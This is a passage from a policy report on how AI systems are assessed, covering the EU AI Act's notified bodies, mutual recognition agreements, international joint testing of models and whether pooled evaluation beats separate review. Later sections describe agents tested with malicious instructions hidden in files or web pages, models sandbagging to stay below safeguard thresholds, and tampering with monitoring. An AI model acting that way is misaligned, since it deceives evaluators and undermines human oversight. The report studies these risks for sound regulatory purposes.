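The AI Act applies the CE system to AI it classes as high-risk. The essential requirements cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Most vendors will assess themselves, including those that sell the recruiting tools discussed earlier.

| Type of AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Remote identification, categorisation or emotion recognition based on biometric data | The vendor, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body |
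| The same systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, where the rules call for a notified body | The market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | The vendor |
| Safety components of products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that assesses the product |
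| General-purpose models | No conformity assessment; the AI Office supervises the developer |

Vendors of biometric systems, which use measurements of a person's body or behaviour such as a face or voice, can assess themselves only if they have standards to follow. Those standards are late. If the EU has published none by the time the rules apply, and the Commission hasn't issued its own specifications, all of these vendors will need a notified body. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, such as hiring and credit, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies. A shortage could therefore keep hiring and credit tools under self-assessment even if self-assessment proved inadequate.

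For AI in products, the Act depends on older product laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to needs outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that the older laws sorted products by their ordinary hazards, before anyone considered the hazards AI might add. Their best example is medical software custom-made for one patient. Medical device law usually exempts custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the software also escapes the AI Act's high-risk rules, even if an error in its treatment advice could kill the patient. The 2026 amendment did not fix this.

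The amendment did fix another gap. Jacobs and colleagues complained that some of the older procedures examine a product but not its maker's quality system, although a one-time inspection is weak evidence about a model that keeps changing. The Commission's first draft added an audit of the quality system but removed the requirements to examine the AI system itself. The final law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires both the audit and the examination.

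The amendment removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

### What the notified body can see

The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the full procedure for biometric systems, and parts of it also apply to AI in products. The notified body assesses the vendor's quality system and technical documentation. It can have full access to the system's training and test data where relevant to its work. If the vendor's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it has to run its own. It can examine the model's internal parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking.

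This is much more access than a bank gets when it buys a model, and probably more than UL has for its AI certificates. The rules also partly address the problem of updates. A vendor must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether the system needs a new assessment or just a supplement to the certificate. But the vendor first judges whether a change matters, as it does under FedRAMP.

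PIP's method would be easy to copy with software. A vendor could show the notified body one model and sell customers another, or switch on extra filters during an audit. Annex VII requires periodic audits and allows further tests, but it doesn't require any of them to be unannounced. A notified body could protect itself cheaply by buying access to the system as an ordinary customer and comparing its answers with those of the certified version.

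### Why general-purpose models go to the AI Office

A large language model does not need its own CE mark or notified body. CE marking for high-risk AI depends on whether a system is suitable for its intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test. Its developer has separate duties under the Act, which the European Commission enforces through its AI Office. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, although the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, says that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity.

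The Commission was already the only supervisor of the models. The amendment refines its role in supervising AI systems whose vendor, or a company in the same group, also built the underlying model. The reasons given in the preamble are the reach and impact of these systems and the need for coherent supervision. The exceptions include AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and systems that financial institutions provide.

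Under these rules, the AI Office would supervise the vendor from the opening example for both its language model and its recruiting tool, because the vendor built both. The employer that uses the tool would still answer to its national authority. If the vendor had built the tool on another company's model, national authorities would supervise both the vendor and the employer.

The amendment also changes who picks the evaluator. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs outside assessment, the vendor applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body. The vendor pays that body directly, but the body acts on the Commission's behalf, a significant departure from the usual model in which the vendor is the client. The Commission can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. The change will probably affect few systems at first, because most high-risk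 uses don't need a notified body.

### The new timetable

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruiting tools and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. According to its preamble, the rules were delayed because standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of these authorities, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the original deadline for setting them up, 2 August 2025.

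The rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but vendors of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a recruiting tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without meeting the new requirements. A vendor that retrains its model every few weeks might soon lose this exemption if authorities treat routine retraining as a significant design change.

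### Too few designated bodies

A firm cannot act as a notified body under the AI Act until its government has an authority to designate it. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities responsible for AI in medical devices. According to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, the German testing company DEKRA has become the first body accredited to audit biometric AI under the Act. A notifying authority still has to designate DEKRA.

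The amendment tries to speed up designation in two ways. First, a firm that wants designation under both the AI Act and a product law can file one application and go through one assessment, so it doesn't have to prove its independence twice. This works only if the product law also provides for the joint procedure. Second, one AI Act designation covers all the listed product laws under which the firm is designated.

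It also gives existing product bodies temporary power to assess AI in the products they already cover. Their governments must already have checked their independence and their competence to judge AI, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble gives this power a term of 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products begin. The operative text gives only the application deadline. If the 18-month limit applies, the temporary power would help manufacturers that want an early certificate but not those that wait until 2028.

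Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warns that the extra year is too short. It expects the designation process to begin perhaps in early 2027, because the EU and national governments must first adopt more rules. That would leave less than two years for governments to designate the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices. The association predicts bottlenecks and practices that differ between countries. Its members would benefit from an easier designation process, but the history of the medical device regulation supports the warning. The first designation under that regulation came in January 2019, about 14 months after bodies could begin applying.

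If AI designations took as long from early 2027, the first would arrive in spring 2028. That would be a few months before the rules for AI in medical devices begin, but too late for biometric systems, whose rules begin in December 2027 and whose vendors can't use the product bodies' temporary power. Biometric vendors may therefore be required to use a notified body when none exists. Published standards would solve this problem by letting them assess themselves, but the systems singled out for outside checking could then reach the market without it.

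### When one body refuses

Suppose a start-up sells software that guesses callers' emotions from their voices, built on another company's model. A notified body refuses to certify it because the training recordings come almost entirely from young native speakers, and the software often labels older callers and people with foreign accents as angry. The start-up wants to apply to another body in a country where it expects a more lenient review.

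The first body has to give detailed reasons for its refusal. Because the fault lies in the training data, it must explain what was wrong with the data, and the start-up has to retrain the system before applying for a new assessment. The start-up can also appeal against the decision. *Article 45* (Future of Life Institute) requires the first body to report the refusal to its national authority and to the other notified bodies, so the second body should already know about the case.

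Each application must include a written declaration that the vendor hasn't lodged the same application with any other notified body. This clearly prevents the start-up from applying to five bodies at once and using whichever approves. Read literally, it also prevents the start-up from taking the unchanged software to a second body after a refusal, because it has already lodged that application. A start-up might argue that the rule covers only open applications. The Act doesn't settle this explicitly, but Commission guidance could.

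After retraining, the start-up can honestly declare that its application is new and take it to any notified body that covers biometric systems. The second body doesn't have to follow the first body's opinion. This is reasonable, since the first body may have been wrong or the problem may be gone, but the second body should ask for the first body's reasons and test the software on older callers and foreign accents.

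The rules are weaker if the start-up expects a refusal and withdraws its application first. Article 45 requires bodies to report refusals but has no specific rule on withdrawn applications. Medical device law handles this better. A manufacturer applying to a new body must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals, and the first body must tell the others about the withdrawal.

The start-up may eventually be able to assess its system itself instead. Once harmonised standards for biometric systems exist, a vendor that fully applies them can choose self-assessment, and Article 43 doesn't exclude a vendor whose system a notified body has refused. The start-up could then retrain its software, follow the standards and sign its own declaration. The first body's notifying authority would have the refusal on file, but Article 45 doesn't require anyone to send it to the market surveillance authority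 that would have to check the declaration.

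## Regulators that accept each other's findings

EU member states can accept certificates from each other's notified bodies because they share product laws and a court that interprets them. Other countries have to negotiate mutual recognition agreements that set how much of each other's work they will accept.

If regulators in Canada and Japan both oversee the vendor's note summariser, Japan's regulator could accept a Canadian laboratory's test data, such as how often the software leaves out an allergy, and apply its own pass mark. It could go further and accept a Canadian auditor's report on how the vendor controls new releases. Or it could accept Canada's final decision, so that Japanese hospitals could buy the software without a review in Japan. Each step saves the vendor more work but leaves Japan's regulator less able to notice a Canadian mistake.

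### Accepting test data

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community and the United States covers six sectors: telecommunication equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational craft, drug manufacturing and medical devices. Each side keeps its own product rules. UNECE (2002), a United Nations body that works on trade standards, explains that in EU agreements of this kind, each party accepts test reports and certificates from the other's evaluators. A laboratory in California can therefore test a radio against European limits, and European authorities will accept the result.

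The parts on telecommunications, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft went into operation. The electrical safety part stalled, although a laboratory can test a forklift charger as repeatably as a radio. OSHA wanted to put European laboratories through its own recognition procedure, and the EU eventually suspended its obligations on electrical safety. *Calling on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, proposes a new annex for machinery and electrical equipment.

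The medical device part of the agreement, which covered reports on manufacturers' quality systems and some product evaluations (Federal Register, 1998), never became fully operational. The drug part, which covered factory inspections, took two decades to work. During the negotiations, the trade magazine MD+DI reported that disputes, mostly over drugs, had delayed the signing and that the FDA's enforcement staff had private doubts. The two sides tried again in 2017. Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) described them as still settling how to protect confidential information and whose inspectors to recognise. The FDA finished recognising the inspectorates of all EU member states in July 2019.

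The *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) from TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, argued that governments should never use such agreements in sensitive areas of health, safety or the environment. That rule would have excluded drug inspections, even though the FDA could check each inspectorate before relying on it. The slow start suggests that regulators shared some of the consumer groups' caution.

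### Accepting an audit report

Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a device maker hires one recognised auditor, whose report goes to the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The audit follows ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, and adds each country's own requirements. The programme began as a pilot in 2014 and has been fully operational since January 2017, according to the FDA.

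The five regulators use the report differently. *MDSAP Audit*, an industry guide, explains that Canada requires MDSAP certification for every device above the lowest risk class. Japan may waive its on-site audit, and the EU only observes the programme, according to *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*. In the United States the programme is voluntary. FDA's *Use of MDSAP* says that the agency accepts the report in place of a routine inspection, but that its rules for all other inspections still apply. If patients report that an infusion pump is failing, the FDA can still send its own inspectors to the factory. Each country also decides separately whether to approve the pump itself.

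### Accepting a certificate

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. More than 30 countries belong to its recognition arrangement, some of which issue certificates while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Members accept the issuing country's decision that a product met the standard, but each government still decides whether to buy it.

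The standard has seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, and evaluators examine a product's design more deeply at each level. Members once recognised certificates up to EAL4, but since 2014 they have automatically recognised ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, as BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* explains. (This BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office, not the British certifier.) Members can recognise a certificate above EAL2 if the evaluator followed a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements and tests that members and industry have agreed on for one type of product.

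Members capped recognition at EAL2 because two laboratories certifying at the same higher level might have done different work. Vendors could largely write their own security claims, and deeper evaluations required more judgement. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement*, from 2012, gives "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results" as the reason for moving to shared profiles. Two countries objected to the limit, and a group of European countries went on recognising higher levels among themselves. The cap was a sensible response to the variation between laboratories, though it may have discouraged some thorough evaluations, since vendors could no longer use them everywhere.

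### What the agreements depend on

All of these agreements rely on trust in the other side's supervision and on standards that are the same in each country or that regulators have judged equivalent. Recognition under the 1998 agreement requires "confidence in the continued reliability of the other Party's conformity assessments", according to the US Commerce Department's copy, *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*. Regulators usually build that confidence by watching each other work. Common Criteria members observe a new country's certifiers before accepting their certificates, and the MDSAP regulators jointly assess the auditors.

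A regulator also needs a way to stop accepting results. The EU suspended the electrical safety annex and left the sectors that worked in place, which would have been harder under a single all-or-nothing agreement. Finally, each regulator keeps the right to do its own inspections. The FDA's power to inspect a factory after a complaint protects patients and gives the agency evidence of how good the shared audits are.

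### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other more than most regulators do. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft design, other authorities usually "validate" the approval, which means they examine selected topics and accept the FAA's findings on the rest.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing employees authorised by the FAA to act on its behalf did much of the checking. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

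Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. They found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Dozens of foreign approvals added little protection against flaws in MCAS because they relied on the FAA's approval, which relied on Boeing's analysis.

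China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) declined to rely on the FAA's judgement of Boeing's repairs. It examined the flight controls well beyond MCAS and sent its own pilots on test flights. EASA cleared the aircraft on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. It let pilots stop a false stall warning that could distract them, and it temporarily banned the autopilot for one type of high-precision landing. Boeing also agreed to make the aircraft more resistant to sensor failures.

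EASA's review therefore produced real improvements and lengthened a 20-month grounding by about a tenth. The delay probably cost airlines less than it would have in normal times, because few people were flying during the pandemic. Repeated review caused a longer delay in China, where airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023, though poor relations between China and the United States may have contributed.

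It is harder to say whether a full European review in 2017 would have prevented the crashes. EASA knew where to look by 2020, but in 2017 its staff would have worked partly from Boeing's documents, which understated how far MCAS could move the tail. Brazil's regulator offers some evidence for separate review, because before the crashes it had listed MCAS among the changes that pilots needed to learn about, though it did not find the fatal flaw. A second review helps much more when the reviewers run their own tests than when they reread the first reviewer's file.

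### Joint tests of AI models

Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes that test advanced models. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

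In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the results for two of them, a set of school maths problems and a set of questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. The F1 score for the second combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

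| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems (GSM8K), % correct | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| Reading questions (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first maths score implied an error rate of about 10%, compared with about 4% in its final score. The three teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how each team's software picked out the model's final answer, and to limits on how long the model could reason. Their results still differed enough that, if all three countries had required 95% correct, the model would have narrowly failed in Britain and passed in the other two.

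The gap in the reading test came from how the teams prompted the model, not from a bug. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two teams gave basic ones. Either approach can be right. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs to know the most a model can do, while a hospital may care more about how it performs for a busy nurse who types a short question. Two institutes that haven't agreed on a test's purpose can therefore both report correct results that differ by nearly ten points.

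The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a second exercise, in early 2025, that examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third exercise covered AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on it without naming the models.

One part of the third exercise, led by Singapore, tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks contained a direct request for something harmful, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page that the agent had to read. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes helped translate tasks and mark the results, so the exercise couldn't show whether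 institutes working separately would have agreed.

It did show how hard the marking is. Two other AI models also judged the agents' behaviour. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for clarification, which people marked as a failure and some AI judges as a pass. People also disagreed with each other, on questions such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The answer to such a question could decide whether the product from the hospital's supplier passes.

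In the other part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each puzzle. They varied the settings one at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Greater randomness in the model's output lowered one model's success rate, although the analysis and the summary of findings are inconsistent about which one.

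Faulty tests also affected the scores. One puzzle gave the agent the wrong file name, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Even with a sound test, a single attempt would be weak evidence, because for about half of the puzzles on the easier benchmark, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Ten attempts reduced the uncertainty only slightly more than five did.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The UK institute says it covers model settings, scoring criteria, efforts to draw out a model's best performance, and records of each test. Following it would have prevented much of the trouble in the first exercise. But it is advice to evaluators, and nobody accredits institutes or private evaluators against it. The Canadian institute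 has also argued that evaluators should withhold details such as test questions on biological weapons. Publishing them could help attackers or let developers train on them, but withholding them makes it harder for another government to check the work.

### Whether any government accepts another's evaluation of a model

No government has publicly agreed to accept another's evaluation of an AI model in place of its own. The UK and Canada have come closest in their stated aims. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced in October that the two countries would work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of security practices, but they are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

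In November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed, but the United States did not. Comparable findings would help a government decide whether to trust another's tests, but the declaration does not require governments to act on those findings.

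The United States and Britain disagreed over who could test models first. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute before a US review, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration dropped the request in October.

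The White House had a real security concern, since a model that finds software flaws could expose unpatched American systems. But the episode showed how easily Britain could lose the ability to test unreleased models itself. The FDA can inspect a device factory when an audit report worries it, while the British institute depends on developers to share their models, and Washington can influence whether they do. If Britain had lost early access, it would have had to rely on American findings it couldn't check, without any agreement on standards.

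The EU's AI Act already allows partial recognition. Evaluators in a country that has an agreement with the EU can do the work of notified bodies if they meet equivalent requirements. Under such an agreement, an American laboratory could certify a biometric system for sale in Europe under European rules. This does not apply to general-purpose models, because notified bodies do not assess them.

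## Whether pooled evaluation is more rigorous

The arguments for shared review so far have mostly concerned cost. Supporters of a single evaluator for AI also claim that it would find more than separate reviewers do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Evaluating an advanced model has high fixed costs, because an evaluator has to write tests, negotiate access and learn how the developer works before it finds anything.
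2. Few people have the necessary skills, and developers give deep access to few outsiders.
3. A body that examines many developers can compare them.
4. One strong evaluator therefore finds more flaws than several weak ones.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises US stockbrokers.

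Even if the first three steps are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone, because several weak evaluators can together catch more flaws than one strong evaluator if they miss different ones.

### What evaluators can see

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and more time, and relies less on the company's own claims. The cost figures are rough estimates.

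| Level | What the auditor can see | Time | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety documents; staff in several departments | Months | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
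| AAL-3, high | All models and internal processes, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections of hardware and buildings | Continuous | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor works mostly through black-box access, sending the model questions and reading the answers, and largely accepts the company's description of its own practices. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests to check that the company ran them as described. AAL-4 auditors assume that the company may be cheating, so they inspect without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

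Brundage and colleagues judged that the best auditing practice at the end of 2025 had reached AAL-1. In their view, one of the first audits at that level was by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Most evaluators had only the access an ordinary user has, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimated that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026 and that the two highest levels would take longer.

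Access has improved since then. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

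A shared evaluator would get deeper access only if the law let it demand access or if developers trusted it more. Even FedRAMP, with the government behind it, could not get Microsoft to explain GCC High's encryption to its reviewers' satisfaction. Developers have a good reason to prefer one evaluator, because every outsider with access to a model's files might leak them. But an auditor shared by several rivals could also pass secrets between them, a concern that Brundage and colleagues mention.

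### Money and skilled people

Three regulators that each bought an AAL-1 audit would spend between $900,000 and $1.8 million in total. Together, they could buy one AAL-2 audit for about the same amount. This supports the claim about fixed costs, at least for deep audits. A regulator that only wants to know how often a chatbot misstates bank fees can find out for much less money and gains less from pooling.

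Skilled evaluators seem to be scarce. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says many assessor organisations are relatively small. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a letter opposing an audit bill, in which trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". The groups had an interest in saying so, but the shortage is plausible. Many people who understand advanced models also own shares in the companies that build them, and Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors.

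The scarcity of experts is a good reason not to have the same few people run the same test three times. It is a weaker reason to put them all in one organisation, because few qualified people would be left outside to check its work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist firms for parts of an audit and take responsibility for the whole. Audits could then share experts without a single permanent evaluator.

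### Comparing developers

An evaluator that audits five developers might notice that four of them restrict which employees can use an unreleased model and the fifth does not. It could also tell a less experienced developer about a safeguard that works elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues count both as benefits of outside auditing, since developers' safety practices are otherwise hard to compare.

Evaluations are hard to compare now because each developer negotiates its own confidential contract with its evaluators, and published reports sometimes don't name the evaluator. Methods also differ, which is why the government institutes' joint tests gave different scores for the same model. A single body would avoid that problem by using one method.

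But separate evaluators can also agree on a method, and any evaluator that sees several developers can compare them. The advantage therefore comes from having many clients and consistent methods, which four evaluators could have as easily as one. A single body might also apply the wrong method consistently, and nobody would have a different result to compare with its own.

### Models that behave differently when tested

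A model's behaviour in a test may not match its behaviour in use. If the developer trained it on similar questions, its score will be too high. A model may also perform worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. Sandbagging on a test of hacking skill, for example, could keep a model below the threshold at which its developer has promised extra safeguards.

A black-box evaluator can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks the skill or is hiding it. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to look for sandbagging with access to the model's internals, and AAL-1 auditors to miss abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out. Adding more AAL-1 auditors would help only if one of them found a better method. This is the best evidence for pooling, because many weaker evaluators can't easily match a stronger one.

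Even a strong evaluator lacks reliable methods for some of the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of this, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing and verification is premature given the state of the science. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

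When nobody knows which method works, several teams trying different methods will probably learn faster than one team with an official method. Each team also needs enough access to try anything interesting, so this kind of research would ideally have several strong evaluators.

### Three weak reviewers or one strong one

Suppose regulators in three countries review the same language model, which has one serious flaw: a user can trick it into revealing other customers' data. For illustration, assume each regulator's reviewer has a 0.4 chance of catching the flaw. If the reviewers' results are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.

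If the regulators pool their money, they can hire one better reviewer with a 0.7 chance of catching the flaw. Three weak reviewers are still more likely to include somebody who notices it.

The result depends heavily on whether the three reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all three share. The probability that they all miss it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.216, or about 0.373, and the pooled reviewer is more likely to catch it.

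Part of that increase arises because each reviewer now catches the flaw only 32% of the time overall. If each reviewer still catches 40% overall, by catching half of the flaws outside the blind spot, all three miss with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.30. This matches the pooled reviewer, so on these numbers three separate reviewers do better only when the blind spot is smaller than about 20%.

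Weak evaluators of AI probably often have the same blind spots. If three AAL-1 auditors all accept a company's description of its security, they will all believe any false statement in it. If they all test the public version of a model, none will find a less protected version that staff use internally. Evaluators who rely on the same public benchmarks will also be misled by the same faulty questions.

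The pooled reviewer's 0.7 is just as uncertain. An AAL-2 audit is clearly more likely to catch a company that ignores its own release policy, because an AAL-1 auditor has little chance of seeing this. But an outsider could discover the data leak in the example by typing the right request, so three teams with different ideas about what to type might well do better than one team with access to the training logs. Pooling therefore helps most with flaws that reviewers can't see without access, and separate review does relatively well with flaws that anyone could find with enough imagination.

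The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for the leading developers, gives some support for using varied evaluation methods. It explains that outside assessors can use a different method to check whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up. A second reviewer who repeats the first one's method adds much less.

### Whether one refusal blocks the product everywhere

So far the example covers only whether somebody catches the flaw. Customers care whether the flawed model reaches them, which depends on what happens after one reviewer objects.

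If each regulator decides only for its own market, the model gets through in each with probability 0.6, so customers in 1.8 of the three markets are exposed on average. A pooled reviewer decides for all three markets at once and lets the model through with probability 0.30, so 0.9 markets are exposed on average. Pooling therefore halves the average number of exposed markets, but it raises the probability that all three are exposed from 0.216 to 0.30.

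The table adds two other arrangements. All the figures assume independent reviewers with no shared blind spot.

| Arrangement | Average markets exposed | Chance that at least one is exposed | Chance that all three are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, each deciding for its own market | 1.8 | 0.936 | 0.216 |
| Three reviewers, and one refusal blocks all markets | 0.65 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
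| Vendor picks one of the three, whose approval opens all markets | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One pooled reviewer for all markets | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If one refusal blocks the model everywhere, separate review is the best arrangement in the table, and a pooled reviewer would need more than a 78.4% chance of catching the flaw to beat three independent reviewers. If each regulator acts alone, separate review is the worst arrangement on two of the three measures, and a pooled reviewer with more than a 40% chance of catching the flaw has a lower average.

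The EU's notified bodies come closest to the third arrangement. In the example, this arrangement has the same average as separate decisions but a much higher chance of failing everywhere, which shows why the EU has to work so hard to keep every body up to standard. The example doesn't show that notified bodies are worse than national regulators, since both have the same 0.4 chance in the comparison.

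Practice often lies between the first two arrangements. After China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, other authorities soon did the same. In the earlier example, if the other regulators copied a refusal about 78% of the time, separate review would expose as few markets on average as pooled review. Regulators can copy a refusal only if they hear about it, so a duty to share refusals and the reasons for them might bring much of the benefit of a common evaluator.

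AI vendors may also spread the benefit of one country's review to others. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems before release and that developers then addressed them. If a developer sells the same version of a model worldwide, a fix that satisfies one institute also protects customers in countries that never tested it. Separate review therefore probably suits flaws in the model itself better than shared certification does. When a country rejects a product because of how it would be used there, for example because it is inaccurate in the local language, the decision is less likely to affect other markets.

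Which column matters also depends on the type of harm. Wrong answers about bank fees hurt the people who receive them, so the average number of exposed markets is a reasonable guide. If the flaw lets the model help someone plan a cyberattack, victims could be anywhere, and approval in one market may be enough to expose them. If three regulators decide separately, there is a 94% chance that at least one lets the model through. The case for pooling is therefore much stronger for dangerous capabilities than for ordinary errors.

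### Conditions for effective evaluation

All of these calculations assume that a caught flaw leads to action. Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). A pooled evaluator that publishes its findings but can't delay a release may find more flaws without preventing more harm.

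The Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside assessment must meet eight conditions to be effective. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that in a badly designed system, evaluators could overlook the most important ways that risks arise or neglect the harms that affect people most, and the system could protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. A single evaluator with the same remit would have had the same problem, however skilled its staff.

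The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, has five demands for evaluators who work inside AI companies:

- They should be independent, with full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
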